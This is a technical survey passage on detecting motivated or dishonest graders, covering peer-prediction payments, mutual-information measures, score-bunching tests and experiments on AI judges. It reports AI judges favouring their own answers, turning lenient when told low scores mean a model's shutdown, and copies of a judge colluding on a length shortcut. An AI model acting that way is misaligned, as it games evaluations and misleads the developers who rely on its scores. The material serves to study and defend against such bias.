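Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, took the second route. For pass/fail scores, their rule works as follows.

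1. Two graders each score several answers in random order, without knowing which ones the system will use for payment.
2. For an answer that both scored, each grader earns 1 if they agree.
3. The system then picks one other answer scored by the first grader and a different one scored by the second. If those two scores match, each grader loses 1.

On average, the payment is therefore the numerator of Cohen's kappa, the observed agreement minus the chance agreement.

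| Pair of graders | Agreement on shared answers | Agreement on unrelated answers | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest graders | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Honest grader and coin-tosser | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Honest grader and one that passes everything | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Two graders that pass everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest grader and one that reverses its verdicts | 0.18 | 0.42 | −0.24 |

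A grader no longer benefits from passing everything. If two graders both reversed their verdicts, each would still receive 0.24, because no one can tell from the scores alone which label means "good".

The payments can be scaled to cover the cost of effort. If careful grading costs a contractor the equivalent of 6 cents an answer, each point must be worth more than 25 cents, since 0.24 × 25 = 6. The payment for a single answer is very noisy, because it is 1, 0 or −1 points. Over 100 shared answers, an honest grader with an honest partner earns about 24 points, with a standard deviation of about 6. The coin-tosser earns about 0, with a standard deviation of 7.

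On longer scales, the rule can reward graders for compressing the scale. If an essay that one grader scores as 1 often gets a 2 from the other, both can gain by writing 1 whenever they would have given a 1 or a 2. This increases their matches on shared essays more than their matches on unrelated essays. Shnayder and colleagues checked whether the condition that prevents this held in 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible scores and for none of the questions with more than three.

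Their own rule counts two scores as a match whenever that pair occurs more often than chance would produce. For scores *i* and *j*, let

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i,j) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is how often the first honest grader gives *i* and the second gives *j* to the same item. Honest graders then earn the sum of all the positive Δs. No other strategy can earn more, because the most any strategy can do is collect every positive term and avoid every negative one. A grader that ignores the items earns 0, since each row and each column of the Δs adds up to 0. For the honest pair, Δ is 0.12 for two passes and 0.12 for two fails, which again gives 0.24.

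The system depends only on which Δs are positive, and with enough items it can estimate this from the scores themselves. But the rule doesn't always force graders to use the full scale. In roughly half of the 104 questions the researchers examined, some scores were interchangeable, so a grader could merge them without losing money.

### When a shortcut pays more than honesty

The most serious objection to peer prediction is that it can reward graders for responding to the wrong feature of the items, such as length. Two graders that pass the 700 longest of 1,000 answers agree on every shared answer and on 58% of unrelated pairs, so each earns 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. Honest graders have to read the answers and earn only 0.24. If the two graders pass the longer half instead, each earns 0.50, the most possible with pass/fail scores.

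Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no improvement to the formula can remove this problem in general. They consider schemes that work without advance knowledge of how honest scores are distributed. Such a scheme uses only the reports, so it can't distinguish reports of quality from reports of length. If graders agree about length at least as closely as they agree about quality, reporting length earns at least as high a reward and saves the effort of reading, so every grader is better off if all of them report length. They show that such a situation exists for every scheme of this kind.

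A developer can break the symmetry with *spot checks*, in which a trusted expert scores a random share of the answers and graders earn more for agreeing with the expert. Gao and colleagues find that using peer prediction for the remaining answers makes matters worse, and that a flat fee works better.

The running example shows why. Suppose a point is worth one dollar, careful grading costs 6 cents an answer, and an expert who is always right checks a share *c* of the answers. For each checked answer, the grader earns its agreement with the expert on that answer minus its agreement with the expert on unrelated answers. An honest grader averages 0.30 points per checked answer, and one that grades by length averages 0.

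With a flat fee for unchecked answers, reading is worthwhile when 0.30*c* is greater than 0.06, so the expert has to check more than 20% of the answers. What the other graders do makes no difference. With peer prediction for unchecked answers, the average earnings are

$$\text{all honest: } 0.30c + 0.24(1-c) - 0.06 \qquad \text{all by length: } 0.42(1-c)$$

The group earns more by being honest only when the expert checks more than 50% of the answers. The extra checks are needed to outweigh what the peer payments offer for using length. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the flat fee needs no more checks than any existing scheme they considered.

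Their standard is strict because honesty must be the most profitable strategy for the whole group. If the other graders are already honest, a grader in this example earns 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18 by reading and 0 by switching to grading by length, so peer prediction keeps it honest without checks. Peer prediction may therefore work for contractors who never meet and have no obvious shortcut in common. It is a poor choice for several copies of one AI judge, which would use the same shortcut without communicating. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

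### Replies to the objection

Shnayder and colleagues reply that their rule is safe when the intended feature pays more than any shortcut. That condition is hard to meet with pass/fail scores. On a batch that is 75% good, even two perfect graders would earn only 0.375, less than the 0.42 for grading by length.

Another reply is based on the fact that careful graders know more than careless ones. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), Kong and Schoenebeck assume that someone who has read an essay closely can guess what score a hasty reader would give it. Their scheme lets graders report both scores, which helps it separate information that takes more effort to get from information that takes less. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) builds on this approach with a scheme that pays reviewers for the information they add beyond signals that take less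 effort to get.

A developer who suspects that graders are going by length can use a simple version of this idea and choose the unrelated answers from among those of similar length. Two graders that go by length would then agree on nearly all the unrelated answers as well as the shared ones, so they would score about 0. Honest graders would still score 0.24 if length has nothing to do with quality. This method works only for shortcuts that the developer has thought of and can measure.

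Spot checks require trustworthy scores, although the developer doesn't have to guess which shortcut graders are taking. A developer with only a few expert scores can use them to check some graders and pay the rest for matching those graders. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind by de Alfaro and others, which arranges students in layers. Teachers' scores determine the payments in the top layer, and students in each lower layer are paid by comparison with their peers. The scheme's guarantee holds only if students know which layer they are in.

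### Mutual information

*Mutual information* measures how much one grader's scores reveal about another's. It generalises the payments above to any kind of report, including written text. It compares how often each pair of reports occurs with how often it would occur if the reports were unrelated. One version, based on a measure called total variation, is

$$I_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y} \left|\,P(x,y) - P(x)P(y)\,\right|$$

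For the honest pair, each of the four combinations of pass and fail differs from its chance frequency by 0.12, so the total is ½ × 4 × 0.12 = 0.24. For the pair that grades by length, each differs by 0.21, which gives 0.42. These totals equal the payments because the positive Δs always make up half of the sum. Shannon's more familiar version uses logarithms and gives 0.23 bits for the honest pair and 0.88 bits for the other.

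According to a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*, a grader can't increase the information its report shares with a peer's by altering the report without looking at the item again. Suppose a grader judges every item honestly, then changes a random half of its fails to passes to please the developer. Its *J* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the information it shares with an honest peer falls from 0.24 to 0.12.

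The theorem doesn't cover a grader that goes back to the item and uses another feature that its peers also use, such as length or the author's name. Mutual information, like ordinary correlation, can't detect severity.

### Do two texts have the same source?

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) applies the idea to text. Calculating the probability of every possible pair of summaries is impossible, so an AI model judges whether two texts appear to come from the same source. Real pairs do, while mismatched pairs combine texts about different sources. The score is the share of real pairs that the model accepts plus the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects, minus one. If it accepts 90% of real pairs and rejects 80% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. This score is the model's Youden's *J*, and it can't exceed the true total-variation information.

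They tested the method on ten datasets of translations, summaries, and reviews of research papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions of each text, under instructions that asked for a faithful version, a different style, distortion or minimal effort. The researchers measured how well the scores separated pairs of faithful texts from pairs in which one text was distorted or low-effort. They used the *AUC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with a distorted or low-effort text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

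The AUC was between 0.70 and 0.77 on the nine sets of translations and summaries, but only 0.54 on the reviews. When GPT-4o-mini was used as an ordinary judge of quality and given the original text, its average AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.73 when it was asked about a shared source.

For one set of summaries, of posts on Reddit, the researchers also altered the surface of the texts in four ways.

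| Alteration | AUC, same-source question | AUC, quality judge with the original post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.655 |
| Changing the case of every fifth character | 0.707 | 0.598 |
| Adding formatting tags | 0.745 | 0.667 |
| Adding the same padding to every text | 0.759 | 0.649 |
| Inserting short codes at intervals | 0.714 | 0.536 |

The same-source question did better in every row. It wasn't always more stable, since the judge's AUC hardly changed when the researchers added tags or padding. These alterations are crude compared with what a system might learn during training. Robertson and Koyejo say that a writer could raise its score by packing in as many details from the source as possible, useful or not, and that their guarantee doesn't cover this.

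The reviews are the closest of these texts to grading, and their results are discouraging. Faithful AI reviews scored 0.901 on average, low-effort AI reviews 0.894, and human reviews 0.818, so a developer who ranked reviewers by this score would have put lazy AI reviewers above human ones. One model wrote all the AI reviews, so they probably mentioned similar things.

### A small model that predicts other models' answers

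Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train the systems that write the answers. Several participant models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates the probability that one participant would write its answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer it read, *s*, earns

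$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

where *A*ₜ is the answer that the expert is predicting. If reading *A*ₛ raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the participant earns ln 4 = 1.39. A misleading answer can lower the probability and earn a negative score.

In the first theorem, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how answers are related before they see any. This is unrealistic for models with different training, so the second theorem allows beliefs to vary. It requires large numbers of participants and experts, whose beliefs are drawn independently from the same population and differ only by a bounded amount, and it shows only that honesty is approximately an equilibrium. In both theorems, each participant has a single private answer to report or distort,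 so neither addresses the objection of Gao and colleagues, in which participants can also coordinate on a feature that takes little effort to assess.

The tests used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

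In evaluation, small experts were often better than large ones at separating honest participants from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert makes little use of the other participant's answer because it can work out the answer itself, while a weak expert relies on that answer and its predictions become much less accurate if the answer is false. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction worked with size differences of more than 100 times.

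Results for individual pairings were less consistent. When honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5 7B answered the same questions, the honest version scored higher 77% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one, but only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert from the same family. A developer therefore has to test possible experts on questions with known answers, as the researchers recommend, so the method still requires some ground truth.

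A method that resists deception may still be a poor measure of accuracy. Across individual answers, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter AI judge had a correlation of 0.24. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy by subject, the correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method also depends on who participates. In one test, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half of the group.

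### Agreement with people and resistance to manipulation

Developers usually choose an automatic grader by how closely its scores follow human ratings. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that this can be misleading when someone has a reason to raise the scores. They compared AI judges with measures of mutual information on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Each method scored a text by comparing it with a reference text about the same item.

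The researchers measured correlations with human ratings on four of the datasets and also altered the texts in two ways. *Degradations*, such as deleting every other sentence, removed or corrupted information and should lower the score. *Manipulations*, such as rephrasing the text, appending empty sentences or making every claim sound more extreme, added no information and shouldn't raise it. The table counts statistically significant results.

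| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30–0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26–0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32–0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21–0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.11–0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Same-source question | 0.04–0.29 | 15 | 0 |
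| Claim-by-claim measure | 0.20–0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The AI judges followed human ratings most closely, and manipulation raised their scores in most of the tests. GEM measures Shannon information using a language model's word probabilities. The same-source question is Robertson and Koyejo's method.

The same-source question's score of 0 in the last column may partly reflect insensitivity to changes in a text rather than resistance to manipulation. A method passes a manipulation test if its score doesn't rise significantly, so one that hardly responds to changes will pass easily, and the same-source question missed 15 of the 37 degradations.

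This doesn't explain why the claim-by-claim measure detected 34 of the 37 degradations. Xu and colleagues designed the measure to split each reference into separate claims. A language model checks how many of those claims the text supports, and the measure then subtracts the text's support for claims from an unrelated reference. Generic text gains nothing, because it fits both references about equally well. None of the 30 manipulations worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 when it did this checking, though 20 of them had worked when it was the judge. The model was the same, so the improvement came from changing what it was asked to do.

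One of the degradations imitates a lazy reviewer by having a model write a new review of each research paper after seeing only the abstract. On a set of reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the claim-by-claim measure gave these reviews significantly lower scores than the originals. None of the four AI judges did, nor did GEM or the same-source question. On medical questions, the lazy version came from a model that had seen only the question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored it 1.18 standard deviations higher than the original. The claim-by-claim measure did not score these lazy versions significantly lower or higher than the originals.

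The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, which every practical method only estimates. If the estimate is always within ε of the true value, for both ordinary and manipulated texts, manipulation can raise the average score by at most 2ε. Nobody knows how large ε is for unusual texts. Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of manipulations and recommend further tests in which an adversary searches for new ones, as a system trained on these scores would in effect do.

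## Comparing scores across thresholds, sources and contexts

A motivated grader shifts some scores to help someone or something, such as a student who needs one more point or an AI system that the grader's own company built, but it can score everything else honestly. Evidence of a motive therefore usually shows up in a conditional distribution, such as the scores near a pass mark or for one source's answers, and pooling all the scores dilutes it.

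### The cost of pooling

Suppose an honest grader passes 70% of answers. It then starts to favour one source, which supplies a tenth of the batch, and passes 90% of that source's answers even though they are no better than the rest. Its overall pass rate rises only to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 72%.

If the developer knows the normal pass rate *p*₀, the number of answers needed to detect a shift to *p*₁ is about

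$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real shift at 80%.

| Answers tested | Normal pass rate | Shifted pass rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 70% | 72% | about 4,100 |
| Only the favoured source's | 70% | 90% | 34 |

The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation for the second row gives 36. An ordinary batch needs about 340 answers to include 34 from the favoured source, which is still only a twelfth of 4,100. If the grader also marked answers from the other sources down slightly, the overall rate might not change.

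In practice the developer has to estimate the normal rate from the other sources, which raises the requirement to about 37 favoured answers and 330 others. The developer may also not know which source to suspect. Testing 20 sources at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average, so each test needs a stricter level of 0.25%, which requires about 68 answers from each source.

These tests cannot detect the coin-tosser, which passes 70% of every source's answers and so looks fair. They also assume that the favoured source's answers are no better than the others. A gap between sources might only mean that one of them writes better answers, as with grader C in the six-item table, which passed more answers from developer X than from Y.

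### Scores just above the pass mark

The clearest human example of motivated grading exposed by a score distribution comes from teachers in New York. High-school students there take the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. Between 2004 and 2010, students had to score at least 55 or 65 on five core exams to graduate, depending on the diploma and the year they started, and teachers at their own school graded the exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.6 million core exams from New York City.

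1. Count the exams at each score.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the scores near 55 and 65.
3. Compare the real counts near each pass mark with the curve. If teachers raised scores, exams will be missing just below the mark and there will be extra ones at or just above it.
4. Average the missing and the extra exams to estimate how many scores the teachers raised.

Suppose the curve predicts 500 exams with scores from 60 to 64, but there are only 300, and there are 200 more exams at 65 than predicted. Then teachers probably raised about 40% of the scores that would have fallen just short of 65.

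The real figure was 43.9%, or 5.7% of all core exams. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were five times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

Students couldn't have aimed for exactly 65, because only the graders had the charts that convert points into final scores. Nearly all the extra maths and science exams were at exactly 55 or 65. Schools had to grade exams in these subjects a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, but if teachers had only been correcting honest mistakes, some exams would have ended up well past 65. Dee and colleagues also looked at tests for younger pupils that had important pass marks but that the state graded centrally. The distribution of those scores was smooth around the pass marks.

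The grading rules then changed twice. In May 2011, after newspapers reported the pattern, the state banned schools from re-scoring exams. In 2012, about half of the city's high schools sent their June exams to central sites, where teachers from other schools graded them. The table shows the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised.

| June exams | Schools that joined central grading in 2012 | Other schools |
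|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12.3% |

By June 2013 every school used central grading, and the pattern had disappeared. The publicity could explain some of the fall in 2011, but not why the two groups of schools diverged in 2012.

The scores showed what the teachers were aiming at, but not why. Pressure on schools to raise results does not seem to explain it. Teachers raised 60.0% of near-miss scores before the city's schools faced formal targets and 42.4% afterwards. In an experiment that tied staff pay partly to exam results, teachers raised 41.3% in schools with the bonus and 44.2% in schools without it. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

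The method worked because the expected curve was smooth and the threshold was known. With hundreds of thousands of students of all abilities, honest grading would not have made 65 several times as common as 64. The bunching also followed the incentive, shrinking at 55 as that mark stopped mattering for graduation. But the method would have missed a teacher who added three points to every exam, because the curve would still have been smooth.

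AI judges rarely meet the first condition, because they use short scales and favour certain numbers. A cluster of 7s on a test with a pass mark of 7 may therefore have nothing to do with the pass mark. To check, a developer could tell the judge that the pass mark is 6 for a random half of the answers and 8 for the other half. If the cluster moves with the pass mark, the pass mark is influencing the scores.

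### Graders who score the same work

When a grader favours a source, there is usually no threshold to examine, but other graders' scores for the same work can replace the smooth curve as the baseline. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging* (Zitzewitz, 2006) compared the scores that Olympic judges on the same panel gave each performance. Judges scored athletes from their own country higher than the rest of the panel did. In ski jumping, the other judges seemed to compensate by scoring those athletes lower, whereas figure-skating judges appeared to trade votes. Vote trading makes this comparison less sensitive because the rest of the panel is no longer neutral.

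The same comparison works for AI judges. Suppose two judges, built on models A and B, grade answers from both models and give these average scores:

| | Answers from model A | Answers from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 |
| Judge B | 6 | 5 |

Judge A is more lenient by 1.5 points on average. Both judges prefer model A's answers, but judge A scores them 2 points higher than model B's, and judge B only 1 point higher. Neither leniency nor an agreed difference in quality can explain this 1-point discrepancy, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Judge A might favour model A, judge B might favour model B, or judge A might be better at noticing real differences.

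Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, turn this arithmetic into a regression that handles many graders and items at once. The authors work at or with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. With the terms needed here, it is

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{source}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \beta_{\text{grader} \times \text{source}}$$

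The first term is the overall average, the second is the grader's leniency, and the next two describe how well the source does and how easy the question is. The last term is the interaction. The result φ is a position on a continuous scale, and a set of estimated cutpoints *c*ⱼ divides that scale into the scores that graders can give:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score} \le j)}{P(\text{score} > j)} = c_j - \phi$$

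The cutpoints let the step from 9 to 10 be harder than the step from 5 to 6. Pass/fail scores have only one cutpoint, and raising the pass rate for one source from 70% to 90% corresponds to an interaction of ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.7/0.3) = 1.35.

The regression can include other properties of the answers, such as length, with a separate effect for each grader. If judge A's apparent favouritism towards model A disappears once length is included, judge A may just give long answers higher scores, and model A writes long answers.

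Graders can have low agreement without scoring at random, because each may consistently apply a different standard. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha for a group of graders was below zero, but it rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated leniency, so most of the disagreement came from these different standards.

All of their examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but aren't evidence about real judges. Like the measures of agreement, the regression can't separate quality from a bias that every grader shares.

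### Voters who depart from past votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. Someone who wants to promote a model can keep voting for it. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024) describes a test that compares each user's votes with past votes on the same pair of models.

Suppose a vote for model B counts as 1 and a vote for model A as 0. For each vote, the test calculates

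$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of past votes at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of past votes}}$$

If 9 of the last 99 voters chose B, a new vote for B gets *p* = 10/100 = 0.1. A small *p* means the vote is unusual. The test combines a user's first *j* votes into *M* = −2 Σ ln *p* and flags the user if *M* is too large. With the chance of a false alarm set at 5%, the limit for ten votes is 37.6, so ten votes with *p* = 0.1 would be flagged because they give *M* = 46.1. The test runs at five randomly chosen points in a user's first 100 votes, so that a manipulator can't plan around it.

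The paper calls the procedure heuristic and says it seemed to work well in small trials, but the formula has two gaps. A vote for A always gets *p* = 1, however unpopular A is, so the formula as printed can't flag somebody who always votes for A. It is also weak when votes are closely divided. If B normally wins 30% of the time, a user who votes for B 100 times in a row reaches *M* = 241, still below the limit of 249. An ordinary binomial test would catch this user quickly, because the chance of even ten such votes in a row is about six in a million.

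Later platforms have taken a similar approach. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, adopted the Chatbot Arena test. *3D Arena* (2025), which ranks systems that generate three-dimensional objects, instead uses binomial tests to check whether each account's votes differ from the community's consensus. It flags an account if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, or 0.4%.

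The other 99.6% may still include dishonest voters. If ordinary users agree with the consensus 70% of the time, an account that opposed it every time would need at least ten votes to be flagged, so accounts with only a few votes can't be flagged. Both tests detect unusual votes, so they can also flag a careful person with unusual taste.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

AI judges often grade answers written by the same model, and a judge that favours those answers has a *self-preference*. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer proves little, because a strong model often does write the better one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to hold answer quality fixed in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*.

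The researchers had 20 models answer the same 100 requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times. For a baseline, the researchers took pairs written by other models, designated one answer in each, and measured how often the judge picked it.

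| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Llama 3.2 3B looks fair only because it nearly always changed its choice when the order of the answers changed. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested each judge on pairs with a large difference in quality, and Llama picked the better answer 51% of the time. Thirteen judges were right on at least 80% of these pairs. Of those, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points and four disfavoured them by more than 8.

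The baseline corrects for less than the paper suggests. It is meant to remove the effect of a judge's general preferences, such as favouring long answers. But either answer in a pair from other models can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences. A judge that tends to choose answers with bullet points, and uses them in its own answers, would still appear to favour itself.

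The results also depend on whether GPT-5 and Gemini judged quality correctly. If they overrate Claude's answers, the supposedly equal alternatives are actually better, and Claude would look biased against itself for correctly preferring them. Human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the method on about 80% of pairs, many of which were difficult by design.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the judges it tested, which handle images as well as text, favoured their own answers. Qwen models also tended to favour one another, doing so in nine of 12 pairings.

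A model can favour its own answers without a motive. A commenter on a forum post about *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* pointed out that to grade an answer, a model in effect has to answer the question again and compare the two. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will write "Sydney" and later mark "Sydney" as correct. It would also mark "Sydney" as correct if another model had written it, so its bias towards its own answers doesn't depend on recognising them. Yang and colleagues' method wouldn't distinguish this from favouritism.

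### The same answer in a different context

A developer can control for quality by having a judge score the same answer twice, changing only the context. Neither the answer's quality nor the judge's mistaken beliefs about its subject can then explain a consistent shift in the score. To test grader C, for example, the developer could swap the labels on answers from X and Y. If C still gives higher scores to the answers labeled X, which now come from Y, the content of X's answers can't explain C's generosity toward X.

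*Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* applies this design to code review. The code stays fixed, the name of the AI model that supposedly wrote it changes, and the judge decides whether to accept the code or test it first. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling answers as the judge's own or as another's can bias judges in both directions.

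The test needs few answers. Suppose a label makes a judge pass 90% of answers instead of 70%, and its verdicts are otherwise stable. One answer in five then changes from fail to pass, and none changes the other way. Six changes in the same direction are enough for significance at the 5% level, and about 39 answers give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. Comparing sources directly takes a similar number of answers, but also requires an assumption about how good each source is. If the judge's verdicts also vary at random, the test needs more answers.

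A source label can still be informative. If a model's code usually works, its name is evidence that a new sample will work too, so a judge that responds to the name may be making a sensible guess. The developer has to decide whether the score should reflect only the answer or also its source. Removing labels doesn't hide a source that the judge can recognise by its style.

### Telling judges what their scores will cause

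*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when given information about the consequences of a score, which is not evidence about the answer. The study used a fixed set of 1,520 answers to prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test safety, and MT-Bench, which tests general quality. The set was divided equally among good answers, subtly harmful or misleading answers, refusals, and openly harmful answers.

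Three judges marked every answer as safe or unsafe under four conditions, making 18,240 judgments. In the first condition, the instructions mentioned no consequences. In the other three, they added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. The table shows how often the judges marked the subtly harmful HarmBench answers as unsafe.

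| Judge | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The rate fell in all nine comparisons. The paper highlights the fall from 33.1% to 23.3%. Its discussion attributes this fall to the threat of shutdown, but the full results list it under the promise of deployment. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more on MT-Bench, from 73.8% to 61.3%, also under the promise of deployment.

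The effect is much less consistent elsewhere. The two safety benchmarks provide 72 comparisons (three judges, four kinds of answer and three consequences on each benchmark). Gupta and colleagues count 58 of them as lenient, but that count includes cases with no change, many of which involved refusals that the judge never marked as unsafe in the first place. Recounting the paper's detailed results gives 46 falls, 10 cases of no change and 16 rises, and most of the falls come from one benchmark.

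| Benchmark | Unsafe rate fell | No change | Unsafe rate rose | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 |

On MT-Bench, all three judges marked refusals as unsafe more often when they knew about consequences.

The paper's significance test treats the 72 comparisons as independent, which they aren't. The judges all graded the same answers, and each rate measured without consequences is the baseline for three comparisons. If that rate is too high by chance, all three will look like falls. Some of the larger falls are significant individually, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole HarmBench result.

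It is harder to tell whether the judges were reacting to the consequences. Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, and they call the opposite result a paradox. But a judge that favoured the model under evaluation would be lenient in all three conditions, since a high score helps the model in each. So would a judge that became more lenient whenever its instructions contained an extra paragraph. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no condition with an irrelevant paragraph of similar length, and none in which high scores would harm the model.

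Greater leniency can make a grader more accurate. The share of good HarmBench answers that Qwen wrongly marked as unsafe fell from 10.0% without consequences to 7.3% with them.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers searched 4,560 of these texts for signs that the judge had considered the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning wouldn't reveal the bias. But the search used a short list of words and phrases, so it would have missed other wordings. Finding no matches at all is also suspicious, because the list included "consequence" and "production", which a judge might well use when discussing dangerous chemicals. The search may have failed, or some of the reasoning may have been missing.

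All three judges are open models from 2024 and early 2025, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The experiment shows that judgments of borderline answers can shift noticeably when a few sentences about consequences are included, but current judges may behave differently.

### Peer opinions and sycophancy

When several AI agents work on a task together, a judge may see their discussion as well as the final answer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on the judge. An agent answered a question, read replies attributed to six named people, and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once with the replies visible and once without.

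The replies strongly affected the agents' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a text classifier estimated the probability that each answer supported a particular false claim. The average was 14.2% when the agents saw no replies and 32.6% when all six replies made that claim. A developer who compared only the final scores therefore couldn't distinguish worse answers from changes in the judge.

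The judges also changed their ratings of identical answers, but in different directions. Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings when it saw six correct replies and lower ratings when it saw six wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed. These shifts could nearly cancel in an average across judges, so each judge needs to be tested separately.

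Unlike a threat of shutdown, replies can help a judge assess an answer. Six correct replies may reveal a mistake the judge missed, in which case a lower rating is an improvement. Guerra and colleagues found that their judges needed such help. On average, four of the judges rated known-correct answers 1.59 points above known-wrong ones when they weren't shown the correct answer, and 3.30 points above when they were.

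Yielding to persuasion that adds no information is closer to sycophancy. Guerra and colleagues cite work by Hwang and others in which persuasive cues, including majority opinions, raised judges' scores for incorrect solutions to maths problems. The solutions were wrong with or without the cues, so better quality can't explain the higher scores. But a judge might treat a majority opinion as evidence, which is different from trying to please somebody.

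A more direct test would have the judge score the same answers twice, once with a note that the person asking hopes the answer is good and once with a note that they hope it is bad. A sycophantic judge should raise its scores in the first case and lower them in the second. A judge that becomes more lenient when its instructions get longer would raise its scores both times.

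## Graders that imitate an honest distribution

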